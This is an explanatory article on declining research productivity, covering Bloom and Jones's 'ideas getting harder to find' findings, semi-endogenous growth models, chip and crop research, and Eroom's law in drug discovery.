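# Declining research productivity and the rising cost of new ideas

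## What does it mean to say that ideas are getting harder to find?

Research productivity is the amount of technical progress that a given quantity of research yields. Economists measure it by dividing the growth rate of some output (crop yields, the density of computer chips, the productivity of a whole economy) by the number of researchers working to raise it. In the United States this ratio has fallen steeply since the 1930s. The country pays for many times more research than it did then, but its economy's productivity grows no faster. This pattern is usually described as ideas getting harder to find, after *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The *American Economic Review* published the final version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

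Living standards rise in the long run mostly because productivity rises, so the finding bears on how long growth can last. If each researcher contributes less than the one before, a country can maintain its growth rate only by adding researchers, which it cannot do forever. Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) conclude from US firms' patents that research still produces ideas as readily as it did in the 1970s, and that other forces have slowed growth.

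### Growth as a product of two terms

Bloom and colleagues start from an accounting identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is defined as growth divided by the number of researchers, so growth always equals research productivity times the number of researchers. Evidence is needed to show how these two terms change over time. If 100 researchers raise productivity by 2 per cent a year, and forty years later it takes 800 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to an eighth of its old level, whatever the cause.

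For a whole economy, the relevant growth is that of total factor productivity, or TFP. Output can rise because more people work or because they have more machines and buildings. Economists estimate how much of the growth in output came from these two sources and call the rest TFP growth. If output rises by 3 per cent in a year and extra labour and capital account for 2 percentage points, TFP has grown by 1 per cent. TFP serves as a proxy for new ideas because they are the main reason to expect it to grow over long periods. It is a rough proxy, since TFP also rises when workers move from badly run firms to well run ones. Bloom and colleagues grant that one might ask how much of TFP growth is innovation at all.

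Ideas have no natural unit, so nobody can say how many went into the transistor. Bloom and colleagues follow a convention in growth theory and define an idea as an improvement of a constant percentage. On this definition, a plant breeder who raises a yield from 50 to 51 bushels an acre and a later one who raises it from 100 to 102 have found the same quantity of ideas, because both gains are 2 per cent, although the second added twice as many bushels. A steady flow of ideas therefore means steady exponential growth, and a claim that ideas are getting harder to find means that each further 1 per cent improvement takes more research. Bloom and colleagues call the definition a convenience and remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short online notice of the working paper, questions why percentages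 should be the benchmark.

The number of researchers also has to be calculated, because most statistics record what firms and governments spend on research. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the budget could hire, which they call the effective number of researchers, or research effort. Correcting only for inflation could make ideas seem harder to find when wages rise faster than prices. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers who each earn $50,000, and its productivity doubles with no change in prices, so wages double too. The same researchers now cost $100 million instead of $50 million. If they still raise productivity by 2 per cent a year, ideas have not become harder to find and growth per researcher is unchanged, but growth per dollar has halved.

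Laboratories buy equipment and materials as well as labour, so the effective number of researchers is larger than any headcount. Bloom and colleagues justify the method with a model in which research uses goods of every kind. If R is research spending, w is the wage, A is the level of technology, and each unit of spending adds a fixed amount α to A, then A grows at the rate αR/A, which equals (αw/A) × (R/w). In the long run wages rise in step with technology, so w/A becomes constant. A constant effective number of researchers, R/w, then produces constant growth. Bloom and colleagues want to test this hypothesis, and dividing spending by the wage gives them the measure of research effort they need. The method also keeps a fall in average talent from appearing as a fall in research productivity. If the ablest people enter research first and later recruits earn less, each later recruit adds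 less to measured effort.

### The idea production function

The identity describes what happened. To say why research productivity should fall, and what follows if it does, economists write down an idea production function, an equation that links research effort and existing technology to the rate of progress:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S^λ

- A is the level of technology: TFP for a whole economy, transistors per chip or bushels per acre for a single product.
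- S is research effort, the effective number of researchers.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
- β (beta) is the diminishing-returns parameter. It governs how fast research productivity falls as technology improves.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelisation parameter. It governs how well researchers who work at the same time add up.

If λ is 1, research productivity is α · A^(−β), and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β. A doubling of technology therefore halves the percentage progress each researcher makes if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

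What does steady growth require? If the growth rate of A is to stay constant, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant as well. The factor A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. Effort S therefore has to grow at exactly that pace to make up for it:

growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A, or growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ β

With β at 3, an economy whose research effort grows by 4.5 per cent a year can sustain 1.5 per cent growth in technology. If effort stops growing, technology keeps improving without an upper limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Starting from 1.5 per cent, that rate would halve after about 22 years and halve again after another 44.

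Economists call models of this kind semi-endogenous. Fort and colleagues contrast them with the model that Paul Romer published in 1990, in which β is zero. In Romer's model, the flow of new ideas is proportional to both the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. Doubling the stock doubles what each researcher adds to it, so each researcher's percentage contribution stays the same, and a fixed number of researchers sustains constant growth forever. Romer considered the possibility that a larger stock would make discovery harder, but set it aside because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

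In Romer's model, a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. If β is above zero, the same subsidy raises growth only temporarily, though it leaves the country richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returns to the rate at which research effort grows, divided by β. Since the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, that rate ultimately depends on population growth.

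Both models share Romer's premise that ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use a design at once without wearing it out. Bloom and colleagues argue that falling research productivity makes this property more important. A discovery that takes ten times as much research as the one before it may still be worthwhile if the whole economy can use it. They interpret the data as evidence against constant research productivity, but not against the rest of Romer's theory.

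The size of β also determines the sense in which ideas are getting harder to find. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to A in absolute terms as technology improves, but less in percentage terms. If β is above 1, the absolute contribution shrinks too. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.2 for computer chips and above 3 for the US economy. A chip researcher today therefore adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, but maintaining exponential growth in chips now takes more researchers. For the economy as a whole, each researcher's contribution has shrunk in both absolute and percentage terms.

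The remaining parameter, λ, allows for duplicated research. Ten teams racing for the same result may produce little more than one team would, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, and the steady growth rate becomes λ times the growth of research effort, divided by β. Bloom and colleagues keep λ at 1 in their main calculations. They argue that wages already correct for the lower talent of extra recruits and that the literature has no agreed alternative value. The economist Michael Kremer even allowed for a λ above 1, since researchers can help one another. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to depend on how fast research expands, since doubling a country's research within a year would cause a good deal of duplication, while doubling it over decades might cause much less.

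Repeating the calculation with λ at 3/4 instead of 1, they find that US research productivity halves every 17 years rather than every 13. The slower decline makes little practical difference, because with λ below 1, a country needs a larger increase in researchers to offset a given fall in productivity. To double S^(3/4) every 17 years, it has to double S about every 13. In slides for a talk also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) note that the time in which research has to double does not depend on λ.

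### Earlier versions of the claim

The idea that discoveries get harder to make is much older than the equation. The physicist Max Planck held that every advance in science makes the next task more difficult, and in 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher turned this remark into a principle of increasing effort, by which a steady pace of discovery takes exponentially growing resources. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price had already described how the numbers of scientists and papers had grown exponentially for generations, much faster than population, and pointed out that this could not continue. Economists came to the subject through patents. As Fort and colleagues recount, Robert Evenson in 1984 and Samuel Kortum in 1993 drew attention to a fall in patents per researcher, which prompted the first models with diminishing returns to knowledge. Charles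 Jones, who later co-wrote the 2017 paper, made the argument about whole economies in 1995. Romer's model implied that growth should have accelerated as the research workforce expanded. The workforce had expanded enormously but growth had not accelerated, so Jones added a diminishing-returns term to Romer's equation. (He wrote φ for what is here 1 − β, and this notation is still common in the later literature.) Kortum in 1997 and Paul Segerstrom in 1998 built related models.

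### The United States since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues make Jones's point again for the US economy, using data that cover a longer period. They measure output as average TFP growth in each decade, using official statistics since 1950 and the economic historian Robert Gordon's estimates for the 1930s and 1940s. Official statisticians treat research and software as a form of capital and subtract their contribution, but Bloom and colleagues add it back because it is what they want to measure. They measure input as national investment in "intellectual property products" divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mainly in research and development but also covers software, books, music and films.

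Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, research effort on this measure rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Nearly all of this fall comes from the rise in effort. If TFP growth had stayed at its 1930s rate, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, so the result hardly depends on the long argument over whether American productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 from the 1960s to the 2000s, although it edged upwards in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than effort rose.

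A 41-fold fall in research productivity is between five and six halvings. Bloom and colleagues put the average decline at 5.1 per cent a year in one part of the working paper and 5.3 per cent in its summary table, and conclude that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. The United States would therefore have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Its actual effort grew 4.3 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 years, so TFP growth slowed. The 13-year figure also depends on how fast the country grew. In the semi-endogenous model, progress uses up the easier gains, so research productivity would fall more slowly in an economy that advanced more slowly.

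β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which TFP grows, and it is 3.4 in the working paper. This figure depends noticeably on the wage used to calculate research effort. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The graduate wage would then understate how fast pay has risen for a researcher of given ability, and the calculation would overstate both the growth of effort and the fall in research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) test this in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* by letting the wage grow one percentage point a year faster and, separately, by replacing it with GDP per person.

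| Wage used to convert spending into researchers | λ | Yearly change in US research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| College earnings (2017 working paper) | 1 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| College earnings (2017 working paper) | 3/4 | −4.1% | not given |
| College earnings, growing 1 point a year faster (2019 appendix) | 1 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| GDP per person (2019 appendix) | 1 | −4.4% | 2.6 |

The appendix also implies a slightly lower main estimate. If one extra point of wage growth brings the decline to 4.1 per cent and β to 2.5, the unadjusted decline of 5.1 per cent corresponds to a β of about 3.1. A value of 3 is a fair summary, though the choice of wage alone could shift it by perhaps half a point either way. The formula for steady growth then gives 4.3 per cent divided by 3.1, or 1.4 per cent, which is close to average TFP growth of roughly 1.5 per cent. This match does not independently test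 the model, because β comes from the same two series.

Measuring research by the number of researchers instead of by spending makes little difference, because the number of full-time researchers in the United States has followed nearly the same path as the spending measure. Bloom and colleagues show that the decline would be as large or larger if the input were the whole world's research, which might be the better measure because American firms also use ideas from abroad. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. With China and Russia included, the total almost doubled between 1994 and 2015.

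National research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so moving on to new technologies, from steam to electricity to semiconductors, has not offset any diminishing returns within each one. If new product lines arrived at a constant rate per researcher, research productivity for the economy as a whole would have stayed constant, even if it fell within each line.

Aggregate data cannot settle an objection that several economists raised in the late 1990s in defence of Romer's result. A growing economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, the team behind each product stays the same size. Each team could then keep improving its product at a constant rate, as in Romer's equation, while the total number of researchers rose sharply and the national growth rate stayed constant. The aggregate data would show a collapse in research productivity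 even though no team had become less productive. Ruling this out requires comparing the number of researchers working on a single product with that product's rate of improvement, which Bloom and colleagues did for computer chips and four crops.

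## How much more research does it take to improve chips and crops?

Chips and crops suit this comparison because each has a consistent measure of progress that goes back decades. For chips, it is the number of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a processor's work, on a single chip. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. At that pace, the number would increase roughly three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014.

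Bloom and colleagues treat the 35 per cent growth rate as constant over the whole period. On that assumption, research productivity fell by the same factor that research effort rose. If progress slowed in the later years, productivity fell by more than that.

### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

Companies do not report what they spend on fitting more transistors onto a chip, so Bloom and colleagues started with the total research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. They then used patents to estimate how much of each budget was relevant. If 40 per cent of a firm's American patents were in the semiconductor class, they counted 40 per cent of its research budget.

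This weighting makes a large difference. The semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. A narrow rule applies the patent share to every firm, so it leaves out most of Intel's recent spending. A broad rule counts the whole budget of firms that mainly make chips and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. In some versions, Bloom and colleagues also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars, because much of their research has little to do with processors.

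Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, a figure they kept in the published article. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. The narrow rule gives an 8-fold rise in research effort, or 11-fold with the halved weights. The broad rule with halved weights gives a 26-fold rise.

Counting Intel's research alone gives a rise of about 350-fold, but mostly because the company itself grew. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. The industry total could also overstate the rise if the early data left out important firms that have since disappeared. Bloom and colleagues included Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce this risk. They worry less about ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science. Borrowed ideas make chip research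 look more productive, so they could explain a fall in productivity only if chip makers had borrowed more in the 1970s than later. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that chip makers did.

The blog Nintil reworked the same data after noticing that Intel accounted for much of the spending, which meant that one large company might have become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its research budget 6.7-fold and its rival AMD only 2.4-fold, yet over the next few years AMD's processors improved much more on a standard speed test. But AMD may have benefited from Intel's earlier work, and it had stopped making its own chips and relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nintil therefore excluded both companies and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting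 for wages, and Nintil concluded that the original result stands.

An 8-fold rise in 20 years is faster than an 18-fold rise in 43. Part of the 8-fold rise probably reflects TSMC's own growth, since the company was only eight years old in 1995. So Nintil's recount is better evidence that research effort rose even with Intel excluded than of how fast it rose.

Chip research also has aims other than density. Nintil tried to exclude them by counting only companies that manufacture chips but do not design them, on the view that power efficiency is a matter of design. The economist Matt Clancy argues in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that if every chip researcher worked on density in 1970, only about 5 per cent could have been doing so by 2015 for the shift in aims to explain the whole fall in research productivity. He accepts that some research moved to other goals, but doubts that so much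 of it did.

### Chip density since 2023

The spending figures that Bloom and colleagues use end in 2014, so the 18-fold rise excludes what chip makers have spent on research during the AI boom. The assumption that chips improve steadily has also become harder to defend. TSMC introduces a new manufacturing process every few years and publishes how much more densely each one packs transistors. Its N3E process entered volume production in late 2023, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail*. The next generation, N2, followed in the last quarter of 2025. N2 fits 15 per cent more transistors than N3E into the same area on a chip with the usual mix of circuits, and up to 20 per cent more on a logic-only chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*.

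A gain of 15 per cent in two years is about 7 per cent a year, so density would take ten years to double. TSMC says that N2P, an improved version of N2, has 1.15 times the density of N3E, and that its A16 process will have up to 1.10 times the density of N2P. TSMC now expects volume production of A16 to begin in 2027, a year later than planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. Together the two gains come to about 26 per cent in a little over three years, so the yearly rate would again be 7 per cent at best. TSMC (2026) has also announced N2U, with 2 to 3 per cent more logic density than N2P, but N2U refines an existing generation and is a poor guide to the pace between generations.

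TSMC's figures are for transistors per unit of area, while Bloom and colleagues measure Moore's law by transistors per chip, so the two are not directly comparable. A manufacturer can also put more transistors on a chip by making it larger or by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. If the number per chip were also growing by only 7 per cent a year, research productivity would be a fifth of what the assumption of 35 per cent implies. It would then have fallen about 90-fold since 1971, even if research effort had not grown since 2014.

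Density also understates what chip research produces today, because it leaves out much of what the research achieved, including savings in power. At the same speed, N2 uses 25 to 30 per cent less power than N3E. How much density understates the output depends on how one values a saving in power against an extra transistor. The saving also weakens Nintil's argument that efficiency comes from design, because here it came from the manufacturing process.

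Smaller gains in density also make it harder to lower the cost of a transistor. Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers, so a process that fits 15 per cent more transistors on each wafer makes them cheaper only if the wafer costs less than 15 per cent more. For A16 that limit is at most 10 per cent, and Tom's Hardware expects A16 to cost more than N2 and N2P. Almost every new process used to make transistors cheaper, but that now depends on how far manufacturers can hold down wafer prices as factories become more expensive.

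### Four crops

Corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago, so its yield can serve as a long-run measure of progress. Bloom and colleagues study US corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. They take average national yields, smooth out the effects of weather and pests, and measure growth over five-year periods. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year.

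"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on crops in two ways, both of which combine public and private spending. The narrow measure covers efforts to improve the seed itself through cross-breeding, which gave farmers hybrid corn, and genetic modification for traits such as insect resistance. The broad measure adds crop protection, mainly the development of herbicides and pesticides. Neither includes research on machinery, farm management or the handling of crops after harvest.

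| Crop, 1969–2009 | Research counted | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | seed only | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn | seed and protection | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | seed only | 23-fold | fell 19-fold | −7.3% |
| Soybeans | seed and protection | 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | seed only | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | −3.4% |
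| Cotton | seed and protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | seed only | 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold | −6.1% |
| Wheat | seed and protection | 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold | −3.3% |

Effort grew much faster under the narrow definition because seed research started from a small base. If the figures are consistent, seed research made up at most about a third of the broad total in 1969. The broad definition is arguably fairer, since a pesticide that saves part of a harvest also raises the yield.

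Dividing the rise in effort by the fall in research productivity gives the change in yield growth. Between the start and end of the period, yield growth more than halved for corn and nearly halved for wheat, but rose by about a quarter for soybeans and almost tripled for cotton. Cotton is an exception because its yield growth rose more than broadly defined effort, which less than doubled. On the narrow definition, effort rose so much that research productivity fell even for cotton.

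The cotton exception rests on the weakest part of the data. Bloom and colleagues explain in their appendix that they had no direct record of how companies divided crop-protection research among crops, so they estimated it by averaging each crop's share of three other totals: sales of crop-protection products, public research on crop protection, and private research on seeds. They had the seed research shares for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and filled in the years between with straight lines. Errors of this kind could plausibly turn cotton's rise of 1.3 per cent a year into a small fall, but could hardly cancel the 12-fold fall for corn.

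Clancy points out that cotton and wheat yields both grew steadily through long periods when research effort hardly changed, so research productivity was not always falling. He also applies his test of shifting aims to corn. Breeders and chemists now work on goals that yield figures largely miss, such as plants that need less pesticide or can survive a drought if one comes. For this shift to explain the whole fall in research productivity for corn, the share of research aimed at yields would have to have dropped by 83 to 95 per cent, depending on the definition of research effort.

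Clancy shows that corn yields per acre rose in Iowa between 1963 and 2020 because farmers grew more than twice as many plants on each acre, while the yield of each plant stayed about the same.

Many people think technology in general advanced more slowly between 1970 and 2020 than in the fifty years before. Clancy's *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*, which an OECD essay summarises, examines American farming as a test case. Yields grew more slowly, as did better measures of farm technology, and neither climate change nor pests easily explains the slowdown. A review article, *Research Productivity and Output Growth in U.S. Agriculture*, is more cautious about the cause. Farm output growth has clearly declined, but it is less clear whether productivity grew more slowly or farmers used less land, labour and other inputs.

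Percentage growth in yields can slow even when yields rise by the same amount each year. A field that gains 2 bushels an acre every year improves by 2 per cent when it yields 100 bushels and by 1.1 per cent when it yields 180. Yields would reach a plateau only if the gain in bushels stopped, as it might if a crop neared a biological limit. The halving of corn's growth rate fits steady gains in bushels about as well as it fits a crop that is running out of improvements.

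### Why a low β can go with a fast decline

For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 per cent a year, which gives a diminishing-returns parameter, β, of 0.2. This is the lowest positive value Bloom and colleagues find. For corn, β is 7.2 on the narrow definition and 4.5 on the broad one, compared with just above 3 for the US economy.

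Yet research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because β measures the loss for each improvement in technology and chips improved very fast. With β at 0.2, each doubling of the number of transistors lowers research productivity by only 13 per cent. But the number doubles every two years, so after 46 years and 23 doublings, research productivity is down to about a twenty-fourth of its initial level. National TFP, growing at 1.5 per cent a year, doubles only once in 46 years. With β at 3, that cuts research productivity to an eighth of its initial level.

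Chips could improve so fast for so long only because research effort kept growing. When progress is steady, research productivity falls at the same rate as effort rises, and β determines only the rate of progress. If chip research had expanded by 4.3 per cent a year, like American research as a whole, its productivity would have fallen by 4.3 per cent a year. The number of transistors on a chip would still have grown by about 22 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years.

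Research on semiconductors grew faster than research in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand drove this growth, since better chips are useful in almost every industry. They also write that research grew faster in semiconductors than in any other part of the economy, but their own crop figures contain exceptions. On the narrow definition, research on corn and soybeans grew by nearly 8 per cent a year, against just under 7 per cent for chips. Yields of both crops grew by little more than 1 per cent a year, which is why β is so high for corn and soybeans.

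### Why β depends on the unit

The size of β also depends on how engineers measure progress. Halving the width of a transistor lets four fit where one did before. If engineers counted how many transistors fit along a line instead of on a surface, the same research would produce growth of 17.5 per cent a year instead of 35. Research productivity would still fall by about 7 per cent a year, because effort would have grown just as much, but β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2.

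If a new measure B equals A^k, then B grows k times as fast as A, and its diminishing-returns parameter is β/k, where β is the parameter for A. A β of 0.2 for transistors and 7.2 for bushels of corn therefore cannot show that diminishing returns are 36 times as severe in corn research. That comparison would make sense only if a 1 per cent gain in transistors and a 1 per cent gain in yield were equal amounts of progress.

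Economists can calculate TFP for a single industry as well as for a country, so it offers a common unit. Bloom and colleagues calculate it for semiconductor manufacturing and agriculture in their appendix. The estimates below assume that researchers' wages grew one percentage point a year faster than college graduates' earnings, so they differ slightly from the paper's main estimates.

| Field and unit of output | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
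|---|---|---|
| Chips: transistors per chip | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Chips: TFP of the semiconductor industry | −4.6% | 0.3 |
| Corn: yield, seed research only | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn: yield, seed and protection research | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Agriculture: TFP, American research | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Agriculture: TFP, global research | −4.5% | 2.7 |
| US economy: TFP | −4.1% | 2.5 |

When measured by TFP, the β for chips is still far below that of agriculture or the whole economy, so counting transistors is not the only reason it is low. The β for agriculture measured by TFP is much more typical than the β for corn measured by yield. This is partly because the estimates cover different research and different years. Another reason is that TFP rises when a new variety saves farmers labour or pesticide, and yield per acre doesn't include those savings.

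## Why did new medicines come to need so much more research?

People who study drug research usually measure progress by counting the new drugs that regulators approve, because medicine has no measure as simple as bushels per acre. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. In 2012, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

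The FDA continued to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while the research cost of each one kept rising, as Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

Eroom's law is based on research spending adjusted for inflation but not for wage growth, which makes the decline steeper. Most of the decline remains after adjusting for wages. With this adjustment, Bloom and colleagues find from an annual survey of American drug companies that research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007. Eroom's law, at its average pace, implies a 17-fold fall over the same period. Real wage growth of about 1.2 per cent a year would account for the difference, although the two series also cover somewhat different companies.

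Bloom and colleagues also use a more generous measure for drug research than for research on crops or chips. They count each drug approval as one unit of output. Measuring approvals as a percentage of the existing stock of drugs would have shown an even larger fall in research productivity.

### Years of life saved

A count of approvals gives a cure and a slight improvement on an old drug the same weight. Bloom and colleagues therefore also estimate the years of life saved by progress against a disease. They multiply the disease's share of all deaths, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If a disease causes 20 per cent of deaths, each death takes away ten years of life, and the death rate falls by 2 per cent, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.02, or 0.04 years per person, which is 40 years for every 1,000 people. They measure the gain in years rather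 than percentages because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount, about 1.8 years a decade in the United States since 1950.

Research spending is hard to divide among diseases, so the measure of research input is the number of publications on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical research. A narrower measure includes only publications that report clinical trials, which test treatments in people.

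| Disease and period | Input counted | Rise in input | Fall in years of life saved per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | clinical trials | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | clinical trials | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
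| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | clinical trials | 24-fold | 25-fold |

By the same division used for crops, the years of life saved each year nearly tripled for all cancers combined, hardly changed for heart disease, and fell by more than a quarter for breast cancer.

The productivity of cancer research rose considerably from 1975 to the mid-1980s, both for all cancers and for breast cancer, and then fell. The number of years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial dropped from more than 8 in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer it dropped from about 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas become easier to find before they become harder. Clancy likewise points out that in some periods, mostly before 1990, a constant amount of medical research brought constant or growing gains.

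Some of this pattern may come from how the death rates were measured. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis. That share rises when doctors find tumours earlier, even if nobody lives longer. Mammography spread during the 1980s, so it could have exaggerated both the rise in breast cancer productivity and the later fall. For heart disease, they use deaths in the whole population aged 55 to 64, and much of the improvement came from fewer people developing the disease. That figure reflects changes in habits such as smoking as well as medical research. The mortality data still support a decline since the 1980s, but its exact size is uncertain.

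### Four proposed causes

In their 2012 paper, Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes of Eroom's law. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem, comparing drug companies to songwriters whose every new song has to beat the Beatles' back catalogue. When a drug's patent expires, other firms can sell generic copies, often for about a tenth of the branded price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 per cent. A company with a new antidepressant has to show that the drug improves on cheap ones that doctors already know and trust.

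This competition drives companies out of the fields where research worked best. Nearly all antibiotics reached the market before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Companies have turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, which decades of research have done little to treat. Scannell argues that approvals per dollar can fall for this reason even if ideas for drugs are as easy to find as ever. Once a good blood-pressure drug exists, a new one is worth much less to the company that finds it, even though it is no harder to discover.

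The second cause is tighter regulation. Congress made drug approval stricter with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Later drug scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely relaxed them. Jack Scannell says in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Pablo Lubroth, that he would no longer call this the "cautious regulator" problem, because regulators reflect what society expects of them. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers could try compounds on patients quickly and with little oversight. This may have been a very productive way to find drugs, but few people would want to bring it back.

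The third explanation is overspending. From at least the 1960s until about 2000, drug companies earned unusually high returns on research. They tended to respond to problems by adding money and staff, and a large research budget became a sign of status. Profits grew fast enough to hide the falling number of drugs per dollar. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but research spending is now the larger of the two. Returns fell after 2000, which should have made companies more careful, and approvals per dollar did stop falling about ten years later. But companies were also moving into new kinds of drugs by then, so the timing is only weak evidence that overspending had been an important cause.

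The last cause is what Scannell and his co-authors called the "basic research–brute force" bias, too much faith that molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge numbers of compounds would produce better drugs. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing compounds against a protein fell tenfold, and DNA sequencing became vastly faster. Yet drug candidates failed in clinical trials more often than they had in the 1970s.

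Scannell told Lubroth how drug discovery changed along with these tools. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, by testing compounds on living tissue, which Scannell recalls was a piece of beating guinea-pig heart. In the early 1970s, chemists working with Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid ran some of their tests in live animals. These tests were slow and covered few compounds, but each one showed how well a compound worked, how the body handled it and what side effects it had. By the 1990s companies usually started with a single protein and looked for the molecule that bound to it most tightly, leaving other properties until later. Early users often ended up with compounds that bound well but had other faults that chemists could no longer correct.

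### How a slightly worse test can cancel out a much larger search

Scannell and Bosley use a mathematical model of drug research as a series of decisions to explain why a hundredfold increase in testing failed to produce more drugs. Companies cannot try every compound in patients, so they use substitutes such as infected mice, cultured cells or computer predictions. The predictive validity of a substitute is how closely its ranking of compounds matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, which is 0 if the two results are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly.

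Suppose that one compound in 100 would work well enough in patients, and that a company tests its compounds in mice and develops only the best-scoring ones. If scores follow a bell curve, as Scannell and Bosley assume in their main analysis, their formula for a single test gives these results:

| Correlation between mice and patients | Compounds tested for each one developed | Share of developed compounds that work |
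|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 15% |

A company that switches from the first test to a faster one with a correlation of 0.4 can test ten times as many compounds and still have slightly fewer successes among those it develops. If the correlation drops to 0.3, even a hundredfold increase in testing doesn't make up for the loss.

A compound can score highly in mice because of something that matters only in mice. If the correlation between scores in mice and in patients is 0.4, a compound's expected advantage in patients is only 0.4 times its advantage in mice, with both measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of how widely scores are spread. In this example, a compound has to be 2.33 standard deviations above average in patients to work. The top thousandth of compounds average 3.37 in mice, so they can be expected to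 average 0.4 × 3.37, or 1.35, in patients, and most fall short. Testing ten times as many compounds and selecting the same number raises their average in mice to 3.96, but their expected average in patients only to 1.58. Improving the correlation to 0.5 would raise the expected average in patients to 1.68 without any extra testing.

Scannell and Bosley find much the same when compounds have to pass several tests. In one calculation, a tenth of all compounds would work in patients, and each of four tests passes a tenth of the starting compounds. If every correlation is 0.9, a company has to screen 22 compounds for each success, and 9 per cent of those that pass all four tests don't work. If every correlation is 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and 52 per cent of those that pass don't work. Adding more tests does little to make up for weak ones. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires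 screening 14 compounds per success, while three tests at 0.6 require 70 and still pass a larger share of failures. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients.

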